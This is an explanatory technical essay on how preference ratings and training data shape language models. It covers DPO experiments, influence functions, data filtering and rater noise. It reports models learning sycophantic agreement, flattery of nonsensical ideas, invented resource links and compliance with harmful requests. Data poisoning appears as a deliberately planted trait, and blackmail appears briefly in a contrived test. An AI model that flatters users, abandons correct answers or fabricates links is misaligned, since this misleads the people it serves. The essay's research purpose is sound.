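Even if raters mostly compare answers of similar quality, that quality need not limit what a model can learn from them, as Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer, on answers that had only two or three.

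| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Headings after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 headings | | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings lowered its number of headings towards three. Training it to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81, and the model ended up making nearly every word a heading. The DPO loss contains no target number of headings, so the preference pairs supply only a direction, and the settings and length of training determine how far the model goes. In the controls, shown in the last two rows, the number fell when the labels were reversed and barely changed when the pairs had no contrast.

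The same thing happens with general quality. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B, after its SFT stage, to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o agreed that the larger model's answer was better 80.5% of the time. The training raised Tülu's average over 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3-billion-parameter model averaged only 57.5. Training on Tülu 3's own preference data, which used answers from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised the average to 63.0. Neither set of preferences came from human raters.

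Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier. Measure a model's skill by how closely its direction lines up with the ideal one, from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect. Take a student at 0.8 and two weak teachers at 0.3 and 0.1. Neither teacher is worth copying, but subtracting the worse from the better leaves a direction that points 0.2 towards the ideal. The student improves if

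(0.3 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.8²) > 0.8 × overlap of the errors

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own. The left side is 0.072, so the overlap has to stay below 0.09. With many dimensions, unrelated errors hardly ever line up that much.

A larger contrast helped only up to about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Chosen answers from a much weaker model gave smaller gains, and two sets of pairs from the largest Qwen models made Tülu worse despite a positive contrast. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. Both findings can hold if quality matters up to the level of the model being trained, where Geng and colleagues saw the benefit plateau.

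The headings experiment suggests that a model trained on human ratings can learn exactly the trait the raters favoured and still take it to a point that the same raters would reject at once. For example, a rater who prefers three headings to two has not indicated whether they would accept 81.

### Small preferences and overused words

Words such as "delve" and "underscore" became a mark of chatbot prose, and some people blamed the raters. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this by having two versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The Base version had no preference training, while Instruct had been through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and other stages. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in Base to 124.9 in Instruct. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, an increase of over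 8,000%, but that percentage is imprecise because 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in a sample of this size. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used all but one of them more often than the human authors had.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like these words. They had Instruct write many versions of the same abstracts and picked 30 pairs of equal length, in which one version had many of the suspect words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people in Africa and Asia, where companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 ratings after excluding careless participants. Raters preferred the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

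A preference that slight could still have an effect. It corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.096, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the word-heavy version by e^0.96, or 2.6, at the optimum. That is much less than the 29-fold rise in "underscore", so part of the words' rise may come from another stage, such as SFT on answers that already contained them. Juzek and Ward reply that no other stage is known to cause overuse, which is true but doesn't rule out the possibility.

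The preference itself is also less certain than the reported significance suggests. It is significant in a simple test on the pooled ratings, but that test treats up to 20 ratings from one person as if they came from different people. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts. They report its estimate of 0.524 as highly significant, but they compared it with 0 rather than 0.5, the value expected if raters had no preference. The standard error is about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

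These raters may also have disliked "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. In pairs where the word-heavy version contained it, that version won only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% in the other pairs. The word may have become too recognisable since Meta collected its ratings, or it may never have improved ratings.

### Looking for the ratings inside the model

Earlier work searched for traces of feedback in a model's internal activations. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained several small models with DPO or RLHF, then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. On the DPO models, the probes distinguished text that would earn good feedback from text that would earn bad feedback at least 99.8% of the time.

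A language model may separate friendly from toxic text before any preference training, so that result doesn't prove that the models had absorbed the ratings. The paper's baseline, an untrained probe, doesn't test this possibility. The probes did poorly when the feedback was graded. In one task, each word had a score from −4 to +4, and the correlation between the probes' estimates and the true scores was between 0.02 and 0.09, where 1 would mean the same order. One probe estimated −0.81 for "precious", which had a true score of 2.7. Still, the probes usually got the sign right, so these models may have learned which words were good without learning how good.

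### Traits in the data and behaviour after training

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between the traits that labels favour and the model's resulting behaviour. The researchers work at Goodfire, which sells tools for this kind of analysis. Their experiments on Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3, show how traits pass from labels to a model, regardless of who supplied the labels.

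Their method resembles that of Movva and colleagues, but the sparse autoencoder is applied to the activations of the model about to be trained instead of an outside model's embeddings. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, after SFT, on both answers in each pair, grouped the patterns the autoencoder found into broader traits, and calculated how much more often each trait appeared in chosen answers than in rejected ones. They used that difference to predict how DPO would change each trait, then trained the model and measured how far the trait had risen or fallen in its answers.

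The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). For traits tied to a particular kind of prompt, they accounted for 58%. Such prompts often make up about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. Both R² values come from prompts in Dolci, so they are weaker evidence of how the model behaves on unfamiliar requests.

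So a trait that the labels favour usually becomes more common, whether or not anyone wanted it. Dolci contains pairs in which a request for something dangerous is presented as fiction, the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, the models complied with harmful requests more often. Ai2 (2026), which created Dolci, attributes part of this regression to such pairs. But DPO also made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests, which most developers would welcome. Sun and colleagues had seen the same general fall in refusals in Olmo.

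The prompt-specific traits included some that no one would have thought to test:

- On sensitive topics the model offered more links to resources, and nearly all of them were invented.
- It praised users who sent it nonsensical ideas about physics, although its scores on general tests of flattery hardly changed.
- It became keen to write a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die.

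The links are the clearest example of how training can reinforce a trait without the quality that made it worth rewarding. A real link to a crisis line is useful, so a label that favours it looks sensible. But the DPO loss raises the probability of text with links in it, whether or not the links work. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plainer account of the same study, describes the model as having learned the appearance of helpfulness.

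To confirm that the method finds real traits, Bhalla and colleagues planted some. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the SFT prompts to mention goblins and added matching preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half its answers, mostly in response to unrelated questions. Because they changed both stages, the ratings alone didn't produce this result, but it shows that a trait can spread well beyond the training examples that contain it.

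Correlated traits were hard to separate even when researchers could inspect the data. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning one of five formatting habits at a time: bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. One method lowers the reward in proportion to how strongly an answer shows the targeted habit. Most of their methods also reduced the other four habits, apparently because they acted on a general preference for decorative formatting. For the invented links, the physics flattery and the fan fiction, the best method reduced the behaviour on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically reliable.

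Bhalla and colleagues searched for the offending fan fiction pairs and deleted them, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. The SFT data contained a larger group of similar examples. The researchers suggest that the remaining pairs rewarded fan fiction in general, and that this strengthened a tendency the model already had.

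## Which individual ratings made the difference

Trait-level analysis averages over thousands of pairs. A developer whose model has become too flattering may also want to find the individual ratings that caused the problem and correct or remove them. Data attribution is the attempt to trace a behaviour back to the training examples that produced it.

### Marginal influence

The marginal influence of a rating is how much the result would change if that one rating were removed or given a different weight. For removal,

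marginal influence = score of the model trained on all ratings − score of the model trained on all but this one

The leave-one-out effect of a rated pair is the difference in score between a model trained on the full dataset and one trained without that pair. The score can be anything a developer can measure, such as accuracy on held-out comparisons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that calculating this effect exactly for every pair takes one training run per pair, plus one for the full set, so a dataset of 15,000 pairs would need 15,001 models.

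Even those runs might not give a usable answer, because training is noisy. In an experiment from *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), an AI auditor removed one of 1,200 training examples because it showed the unwanted behaviour and an earlier filter had missed it. Removing it should have made the behaviour rarer, if it had any effect, but the rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8% in one training run and from 35.5% to 41.8% on average over three runs. Differences of that size between runs would hide the effect of almost any single rating.

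### Influence functions

Influence functions, which come from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate marginal influence from one trained model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to preference pairs. For a quantity f, such as a reward model's loss on a set of trusted comparisons,

influence of a pair on f = −(gradient of f)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on that pair)

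A gradient is a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which a quantity changes as that parameter increases. The last term describes how the pair pushes on the parameters during training. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss curves, meaning how its gradient changes as the parameters move. Multiplying by the inverse of H converts the push into a movement of the parameters, which is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. Multiplying by the gradient of f converts that movement into a change in f. The formula gives the change per unit of extra weight on the pair, so removing one pair out of n changes f by about −1/n times the influence.

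A reward model with a single parameter w shows how good the estimate is. Suppose w is the extra reward for the longer of two answers, and raters chose the longer answer in 7 of 10 pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model also gives the longer answer a 70% chance of winning, so w is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The curvature of the loss at that point is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The gradient is −0.3 for a pair the longer answer won and 0.7 for a pair it lost.

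| Rating removed | Estimated change in w | Actual change after refitting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of the 7 for the longer answer | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| One of the 3 for the shorter answer | +0.33 | +0.41 |

Each minority rating has more than twice the influence of a majority one. The estimates are somewhat too small because each of the ten ratings is a large share of the data. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, the estimate for a minority rating is within 0.2% of the true change.

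The formula assumes that the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point), that training has reached that point, and that the change in weight is tiny. The first two conditions hold for the one-parameter model but not for a language model, because its loss has many low points and developers usually stop training before reaching one. Removing thousands of ratings together also violates the third condition.

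The Hessian is too large to calculate. Min and colleagues trained 42 million parameters of their reward model, for which a full Hessian would contain about 1.8 quadrillion numbers. They used an approximation that needs only dot products between gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Zhang and colleagues replaced the Hessian with the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. Influence then depends on how well a pair's gradient aligns with the average gradient on trusted pairs. DPO's weighting also gives little influence to pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin. Even this simplified calculation took about 10 hours for 5,000 pairs and a model with a billion parameters.

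Zhang and colleagues scored 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs by how much training on each was predicted to improve a model's performance on 3,000 others, then continued DPO separately on the lowest, middle and highest third. Loss on unseen pairs fell steadily with the middle third, rose with the lowest, and fell at first and then rose with the highest. The researchers think the highest scores partly reflect quirks of the 3,000 reference pairs, whose labels are imperfect. They also found that a pair can help one model and harm another.

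### Finding biased labels in a reward model

Min and colleagues tested whether influence functions can find bad ratings by deliberately flipping some labels. In a set of 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, they flipped 6.56% of the labels, about 980, to favour the longer answer. In a second set of 15,000, they flipped 4.17%, about 630, to favour the more flattering answer. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each set and estimated how much each training pair raised the model's loss on trusted comparisons. These comparisons were 2,629 pairs in which raters had chosen the shorter answer, for the length test, and 171 pairs in which the less flattering answer had won, for the flattery test.

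Influence functions scored a randomly chosen flipped pair higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Other scoring methods, such as the reward model's uncertainty, did so about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions also found 5.3% more of the length flips and 14.8% more of the flattery flips than GPT-4o did when it read the pairs directly.

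The scores depend on the choice of trusted comparisons. As few as 50 were enough, but using comparisons from a different dataset lowered the figure for length from 80% to 62%. Influence functions therefore find ratings that conflict with a chosen standard. A developer who trusted comparisons in which long answers won would get a very different list of ratings.

Min and colleagues then applied the method to HH-RLHF's original labels, using the trusted comparisons for length, and had people check the 100 pairs it scored as most harmful. The checkers judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 too close to call. Of 100 random pairs, 13 were judged mislabelled, 69 correct and 18 too close to call. The flagged pairs are a good place to start checking, but deleting them all would also discard 38 correct ratings.

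These experiments measure effects on a reward model, but a change in the reward model does not necessarily change the language model that developers later train with it. Tracing a rating's effect on the final language model would also require finding out which scored answers changed that model during reinforcement learning.

That second part is difficult even in a simple case. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to reply with one made-up word whenever a prompt contained another. A short round of SFT introduced the behavior, and reinforcement learning then gave extra reward to some of the answers that contained the reply word. In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without the boosted answers made the behavior 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of other answers made no difference. The boosted answers were therefore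 a real cause of the behavior for attribution methods to find.

The usual gradient methods picked out boosted answers at more than four times the rate expected by chance. But a control that used no information about the habit, and ranked training steps only by gradient size, did as well or better in two of three runs. Both mostly detected which steps had changed the model at all. When Nautiyal scored answers one by one and adjusted for their fluency, the results varied between training runs, and in one case between two batches of answers from the same model. The model was small and the habit artificial, but a single attribution result from reinforcement learning is weak evidence.

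### Comparing activations

DPO has no separate reward model, so researchers can trace a behaviour directly to preference pairs. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri did this in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). They studied OLMo 2 7B, which after DPO complied with some harmful requests that it had refused after SFT, provided that the request came with an instruction about format. Their method compares activations instead of gradients:

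1. Collect test prompts on which the model refuses before DPO and complies after it. Run both answers through the SFT model, average the activations over each answer, and subtract those for the refusal from those for the compliant answer. The mean over 150 prompts gives a direction for the behaviour.
2. Calculate the difference in activations between the chosen and the rejected answer in each preference pair, as Sun and colleagues did for Olmo 3.
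3. Rank the pairs by cosine similarity with the behaviour's direction. The similarity is 1 if a pair points the same way, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it points the opposite way.
4. Remove the top-ranked pairs or swap their labels, repeat DPO from the SFT model, and measure the behaviour again.

Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs cut the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs cut it by 78% but slightly lowered the model's score on a mathematics test. It makes sense that swapping had a larger effect, because removing a pair with a similarity of 1 changes its contribution to 0, while swapping its labels changes it to −1. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so the labels looked wrong to a human reader too.

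Once the behaviour's direction had been computed, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for having GPT-5-mini read every pair. The two more expensive methods worked better when Xiao and Aranguri removed only a few pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000. An even simpler method, dropping the data from 4 of the 20 models that generated it, cut the behaviour by 84%. Language models generated this preference data, so the experiment identifies influential pairs but doesn't measure the influence of human raters.

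### Concept Influence

Influence functions normally start from a particular test answer, so they can pick training examples that share its vocabulary instead of the behaviour of interest. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a model recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training text about legal terms and tax relief.

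The researchers, several of them at the safety organisation FAR.AI, replaced the gradient of the test answer's loss with the gradient of a concept's activation. A concept here is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice. For the revenge answer, Concept Influence pointed to training text about criminality and conspiracy theories. Kowal and colleagues also derived two shortcuts by leaving out first the Hessian and then the gradients:

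| Method | What it calculates for a training example | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vector filter | How far the example's activations point along the concept | 57 |
| Projection difference | The same, minus the figure for the model's own answer to that prompt | 142 |
| Influence function | Effect on the loss for a test answer | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the concept's activation | 1,170 |

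At these rates, 378,000 examples would take about 6 hours with the vector filter and 5 days with Concept Influence. The times for the two slower methods don't include the time needed to invert the Hessian.

To compare the methods' accuracy, Kowal and colleagues mixed harmless examples with equal numbers of bad ones, such as wrong medical advice, insecure code or faulty mathematics. They then removed the examples each method ranked highest and retrained the model. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The shortcuts were competitive when the training examples resembled the test questions, as they did for medical advice. On faulty mathematics, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the bad examples.

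On a real dataset, however, the vector filter, which needs the least compute, did best. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations in OpenAssistant's collection raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its harmfulness score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but raised the harmfulness score only to 0.8.

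All of these tests used SFT examples, so they don't show how well Concept Influence works on preference pairs. The activation method that Xiao and Aranguri used on OLMo 2 is similar to the projection difference, but it uses the rejected answer instead of the model's own.

### Redundant ratings and the Shapley value

Even a perfect measurement of marginal influence can be misleading. Suppose three raters compare two answers, and the dataset marks answer A as chosen if at least two of them pick it. All three pick A. Removing any one rating still leaves two votes for A, so each rating has a marginal influence of zero, although together they decided the label.

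Marginal influence can also overstate the effect of ratings. If two raters pick A and one picks B, removing either vote for A changes the label. Each of those votes gets credit for the whole outcome, so the credits add up to twice the actual effect.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the credit into shares that always add up to the total. A rating's Shapley value is how much the result changes when that rating is added, averaged over every order in which the ratings could be added one at a time. Three raters can be added in six orders. When all three pick A, the second rater added always settles the label, and each rater is second in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit. In the two-to-one vote, whichever supporter of A is added later settles the label, so each supporter gets half and the dissenter gets nothing.

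Calculating an exact Shapley value requires training a separate model on every possible subset of the ratings and measuring the result. Three ratings have 8 subsets, 20 have more than a million, and for 15,000 pairs the number of subsets has 4,516 digits. Kowal and colleagues consider exact Shapley values too computationally demanding even for small models. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes a broader shift from exact attribution methods to approximations as models grew.

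One way to approximate the credit is to average over a random sample of orders. With 100 sampled orders, each of the three unanimous raters would typically get between 28% and 38% of the credit instead of exactly a third. Another way, called datamodelling, is to train models on many random subsets of the data and fit a formula that predicts the result from which examples were included.

Redundancy is also a problem for influence functions, because they estimate marginal influence. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) gave early evidence of this problem, finding no small set of examples that was critical to learning a concept. A recent study of flattery shows that redundancy can be extreme in preference data.

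### Flattery spread over a whole dataset

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and challenged their correct answers with a reply such as "Are you sure?" Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

The cause was not visible in any individual pair. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 DPO pairs contained more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. None of those 11 showed the model giving up a correct answer. Chosen answers were no more likely than rejected ones to agree with the user. Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method and removed as many as 60,000, but the behaviour hardly changed.

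The explanation appears to be which models wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote every chosen answer and a very small one wrote every rejected answer. When challenged in the same way, the large model gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the small one. Olmo seems to have picked up this tendency during DPO from answers on unrelated subjects. When Blank and colleagues trained Olmo on this half alone, it gave way 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they reversed the labels.

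These pairs are in the same position as the three unanimous raters. About 75,000 of them produced as much of the behaviour as the full dataset, so a developer could delete over 70% of the data without reducing it. Yet the behaviour depended almost entirely on which answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. No person labelled this half, because the larger model's answer was automatically marked as preferred. Human raters could produce the same effect if they consistently preferred the answers of a model that gives way easily.

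### Retraining as a check

An attribution score is a prediction about what would happen if the data were different, and retraining the model tests it. If the scores are right, removing the top-ranked examples should change the behaviour more than removing the same number at random.

In Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues' *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the scores passed this test. The researchers trained Olmo 3 7B, after SFT, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The resulting model gave harmful answers to about 45% of questions on other subjects. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained 12 times for each way of choosing them:

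| Examples removed | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The ranking clearly contains information, but removing the fifth of the examples ranked most influential left most of the behaviour in place. Redundancy is again the likely reason, since a random 5% of the examples produced the full effect. Paulo and colleagues also found that influence scores worked best on the model that had produced them, as Zhang and colleagues' results for preference pairs would suggest.

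Spotting bad examples and finding influential ones are different tasks. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice, a safety classifier called WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, while influence scores made more mistakes. Yet filtering with WildGuard was no better at changing the model's behaviour than filtering by influence scores. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) also found that gradients and an AI judge remove different examples from Tülu 3's training data. In one set of mathematics problems, the gradient method more often removed solutions containing Python errors, which a judge screening for unsafe content would be unlikely to flag.

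Filtering worked much less well for ordinary assistant behaviour. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 SFT examples, a 1% sample of the full set. They chose seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each one, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest by an AI judge, probes, activations or influence functions, then retrained the model. For every behaviour except refusal, these methods generally did no better than removing examples at random.

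About 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top 10% did not make the model use such wording less often. Rosser and Lee also deleted every bold marker from the training text, and the model used bold in as many answers as before.

The methods themselves were not useless. As a check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and each method removed the 6,000 examples that it ranked highest:

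| Method | Risky examples among those removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No removal | | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 97% | 0.0% |

When a distinct group of examples caused an effect, attribution could identify those examples, and removing them reduced the effect. Influence functions required the most compute of the methods here but did barely better than removing examples at random.

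### Why filtering often fails

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations. One is that SFT does teach these behaviours, but through weak signals spread over nearly all the examples, as with flattery in Olmo 3's preference pairs. The other is that the model already had the behaviours before SFT, as part of an assistant-like character it learned from earlier training text, so almost any SFT data would bring out the whole character.

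The second explanation has some support. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same behaviours, including presenting both sides and a liberal lean. Starting the untuned model's reasoning with "Okay," also made it behave more like the fine-tuned model, and in some cases just like it. Filtering worked somewhat better on an earlier checkpoint, which had seen less assistant-like text. Refusal was the exception throughout. It did not increase after training on code alone, and it returned when Rosser and Lee added back the examples that ranked highest for it, as one would expect if a small share of the examples caused it.

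Google DeepMind's interpretability team lists further possibilities, such as filters missing mild examples of a trait, or prompts that leave the right behaviour unclear. To separate them, the team trained Gemini 3 Flash, before its usual SFT, on the same 10,000 Olmo SFT prompts with answers from either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Olmo's original data. One trait under study, doubting that the year is really 2026, appeared with Gemini's answers but not with Olmo's, so neither the prompts nor Gemini's initial training could be the whole cause.

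The team then looked at the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The same happened with blackmail in a contrived test when the team replaced the answers to 540 role-play prompts or dropped those prompts. After a deletion, the model apparently still learns the trait from the rest of Gemini's answers, either because they contain milder forms of it or because they imply a character that would have it. The team could not tell which. Replacing the answers gives the model contrary examples.

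Bhalla and colleagues saw a similar limit when they tried to remove traits they had planted in a model's training data. Deleting the relevant tokens removed broad traits less reliably than the other methods they tried, which included changing the reward.

Removing comparisons from the dataset estimates how the model would have turned out without them, while reversing their ratings tests whether the change in the model depends on which response was marked as better. A developer who only removed pairs from Olmo 3's dataset might wrongly conclude that the preference data had nothing to do with the model's flattery.

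## Inconsistent raters and noisy labels

Raters sometimes choose labels they wouldn't choose on careful, repeated judgement. This label noise limits how much ratings change a model, because contradictory labels push the model in opposite directions and partly cancel. The size of the effect depends on why raters contradict themselves and each other, since some errors average out over many labels and others don't.

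### Four routes to the same label

Take the earlier career prompt, where answer A gives more ideas and answer B more sympathy. A rater might pick B for any of these reasons:

- **Slip:** the rater meant to pick A but skimmed the text or clicked the wrong button.
- **Judgement made up on the spot:** the rater has no settled view about sympathy in such answers and went with whatever stood out that day.
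- **Misread criterion:** the instructions asked for the more useful answer, and the rater took "useful" to mean "comforting".
- **Stable preference:** the rater understood the instructions, likes sympathetic answers and would pick B again next month.

A rater may slip, make up a judgement or misread the criterion, and the dataset records the same label in each case. Asking the same rater again reveals many slips and made-up judgements, because the choice often changes. It doesn't reveal a misread criterion, because a rater who always reads "useful" as "comforting" will answer consistently.

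Clearer questions can help with misreadings. In an experiment for *DMoERM* (2024), three raters compared pairs of creative texts. For some pairs they chose the better text directly, and for others they first scored five separate points, such as readability and logic. They agreed on the overall choice more often when they scored the points first.

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, tracked raters' mouse movements as they read a prompt and two answers. Re-reading was associated with higher agreement between raters, while long reading paths and times were associated with lower agreement. If a rater disagrees with the others after reading for a long time, the cause is probably a hard pair of answers rather than carelessness.

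### Agreement between raters

Two people comparing the same two answers usually agree 60% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if they guessed. Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with each other 72% to 73% of the time. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers 63% of the time.

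Raters agree less often when they have more options. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters each chose from four labels. All three agreed on 39% of the items and all three differed on 8%, so two raters picked at random agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 25% if they had guessed at random. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which covers OpenAI's GPT-2 experiments, reports that researchers and hired raters agreed on the best of several continuations 44% of the time for the sentiment task and 38% for summaries of Reddit posts.

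How often raters agree depends as much on the difficulty of the comparison as on the raters. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%, so few of their disagreements came from firm differences in taste.

Some published agreement figures are much higher because the developers removed disagreements before calculating them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The developers had collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The figure describes the cleaned dataset that a model trains on, but doesn't measure how often people agree.

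### Agreement with oneself

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether raters repeat their own choices. Ten people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few people, the difference could be due to chance. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so not all the changes were reversals.

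That 68% is no higher than the agreement between different people in most of the datasets above. If raters were equally inconsistent elsewhere, much of the disagreement between them would come from noise in each person's ratings rather than from lasting differences between people. But people are more consistent on some questions than others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were, not which was better. After a long delay and with the order reversed, they gave exactly the same rating on a five-point scale in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity.

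Averaging over several raters makes scores more reliable. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had people score answers from 1 to 100. For written answers, the reliability of one rater's score was 0.24, meaning that about a quarter of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves and the rest from the raters and chance. For an average over k raters, a standard formula gives

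reliability of the average = k × 0.24 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.24)

With three raters that is 0.49, and with nine it is 0.74. Many preference datasets have one rating per pair.

### The arithmetic of random errors

An agreement rate can be turned into an error rate if raters err independently. Suppose each pair has a better answer and each rater picks it with probability q. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

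agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

When two raters agree 75% of the time, q is about 0.85, so each rater is wrong about 15% of the time. This is lower than the 25% disagreement rate because either rater's error can cause a disagreement.

A label that is always right carries one bit of information, enough to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A label that is right 85% of the time carries

1 + 0.85 × log₂(0.85) + 0.15 × log₂(0.15)

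or about 0.4 bits. Errors also raise the number of labels needed to detect a preference. Without errors, the better answer on a clear-cut pair leads by 100 percentage points. With 15% errors it leads by 85 − 15, or about 70 points. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a lead 0.7 times as large takes about 1/0.7², or twice as many labels, to stand out equally well. In general the factor is 1 / (2 × agreement − 1).

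| Agreement | Each rater right | Bits per label | Labels needed, compared with no errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 63% (HH-RLHF) | 75% | 0.20 | 3.8 times |
| 73% (InstructGPT) | 84% | 0.36 | 2.2 times |
| 75% | 85% | 0.40 | 2.0 times |
| 80% (easiest summaries) | 89% | 0.49 | 1.7 times |

Noise also makes preferences look weaker than they are. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, prove that a reward model trained to its optimum on noisy labels learns the mixture

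observed preference = (1 − error rate) × true preference + error rate × (1 − true preference)

They show the same for the reward implied by DPO. If 90% of careful judgements would favour answer A, raters who err 15% of the time choose A in only 78% of cases. The log-odds, which equal the Bradley-Terry reward gap, fall from ln(90/10) = 2.20 to ln(78/22) = 1.27.

Training to the optimum of the RLHF objective shifts the log-odds of an answer by the reward gap divided by β, so the model moves about 40% less if β is fixed. At β = 1, an answer that starts at 50% rises to 78% instead of 90%. A developer could lower β to compensate, but no single value corrects every preference, because noise shrinks strong preferences more than weak ones. The same errors cut the log-odds of a 60% preference by 30% and those of a 99% preference by 63%.

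These results assume that every pair has a better answer, that all raters have the same error rate on all pairs, and that raters make mistakes independently. Agreement would also be 75% if half the pairs were so easy that everyone agreed, and people chose at random on the other half because the answers were equally good. The labels on the easy pairs would then have no errors.

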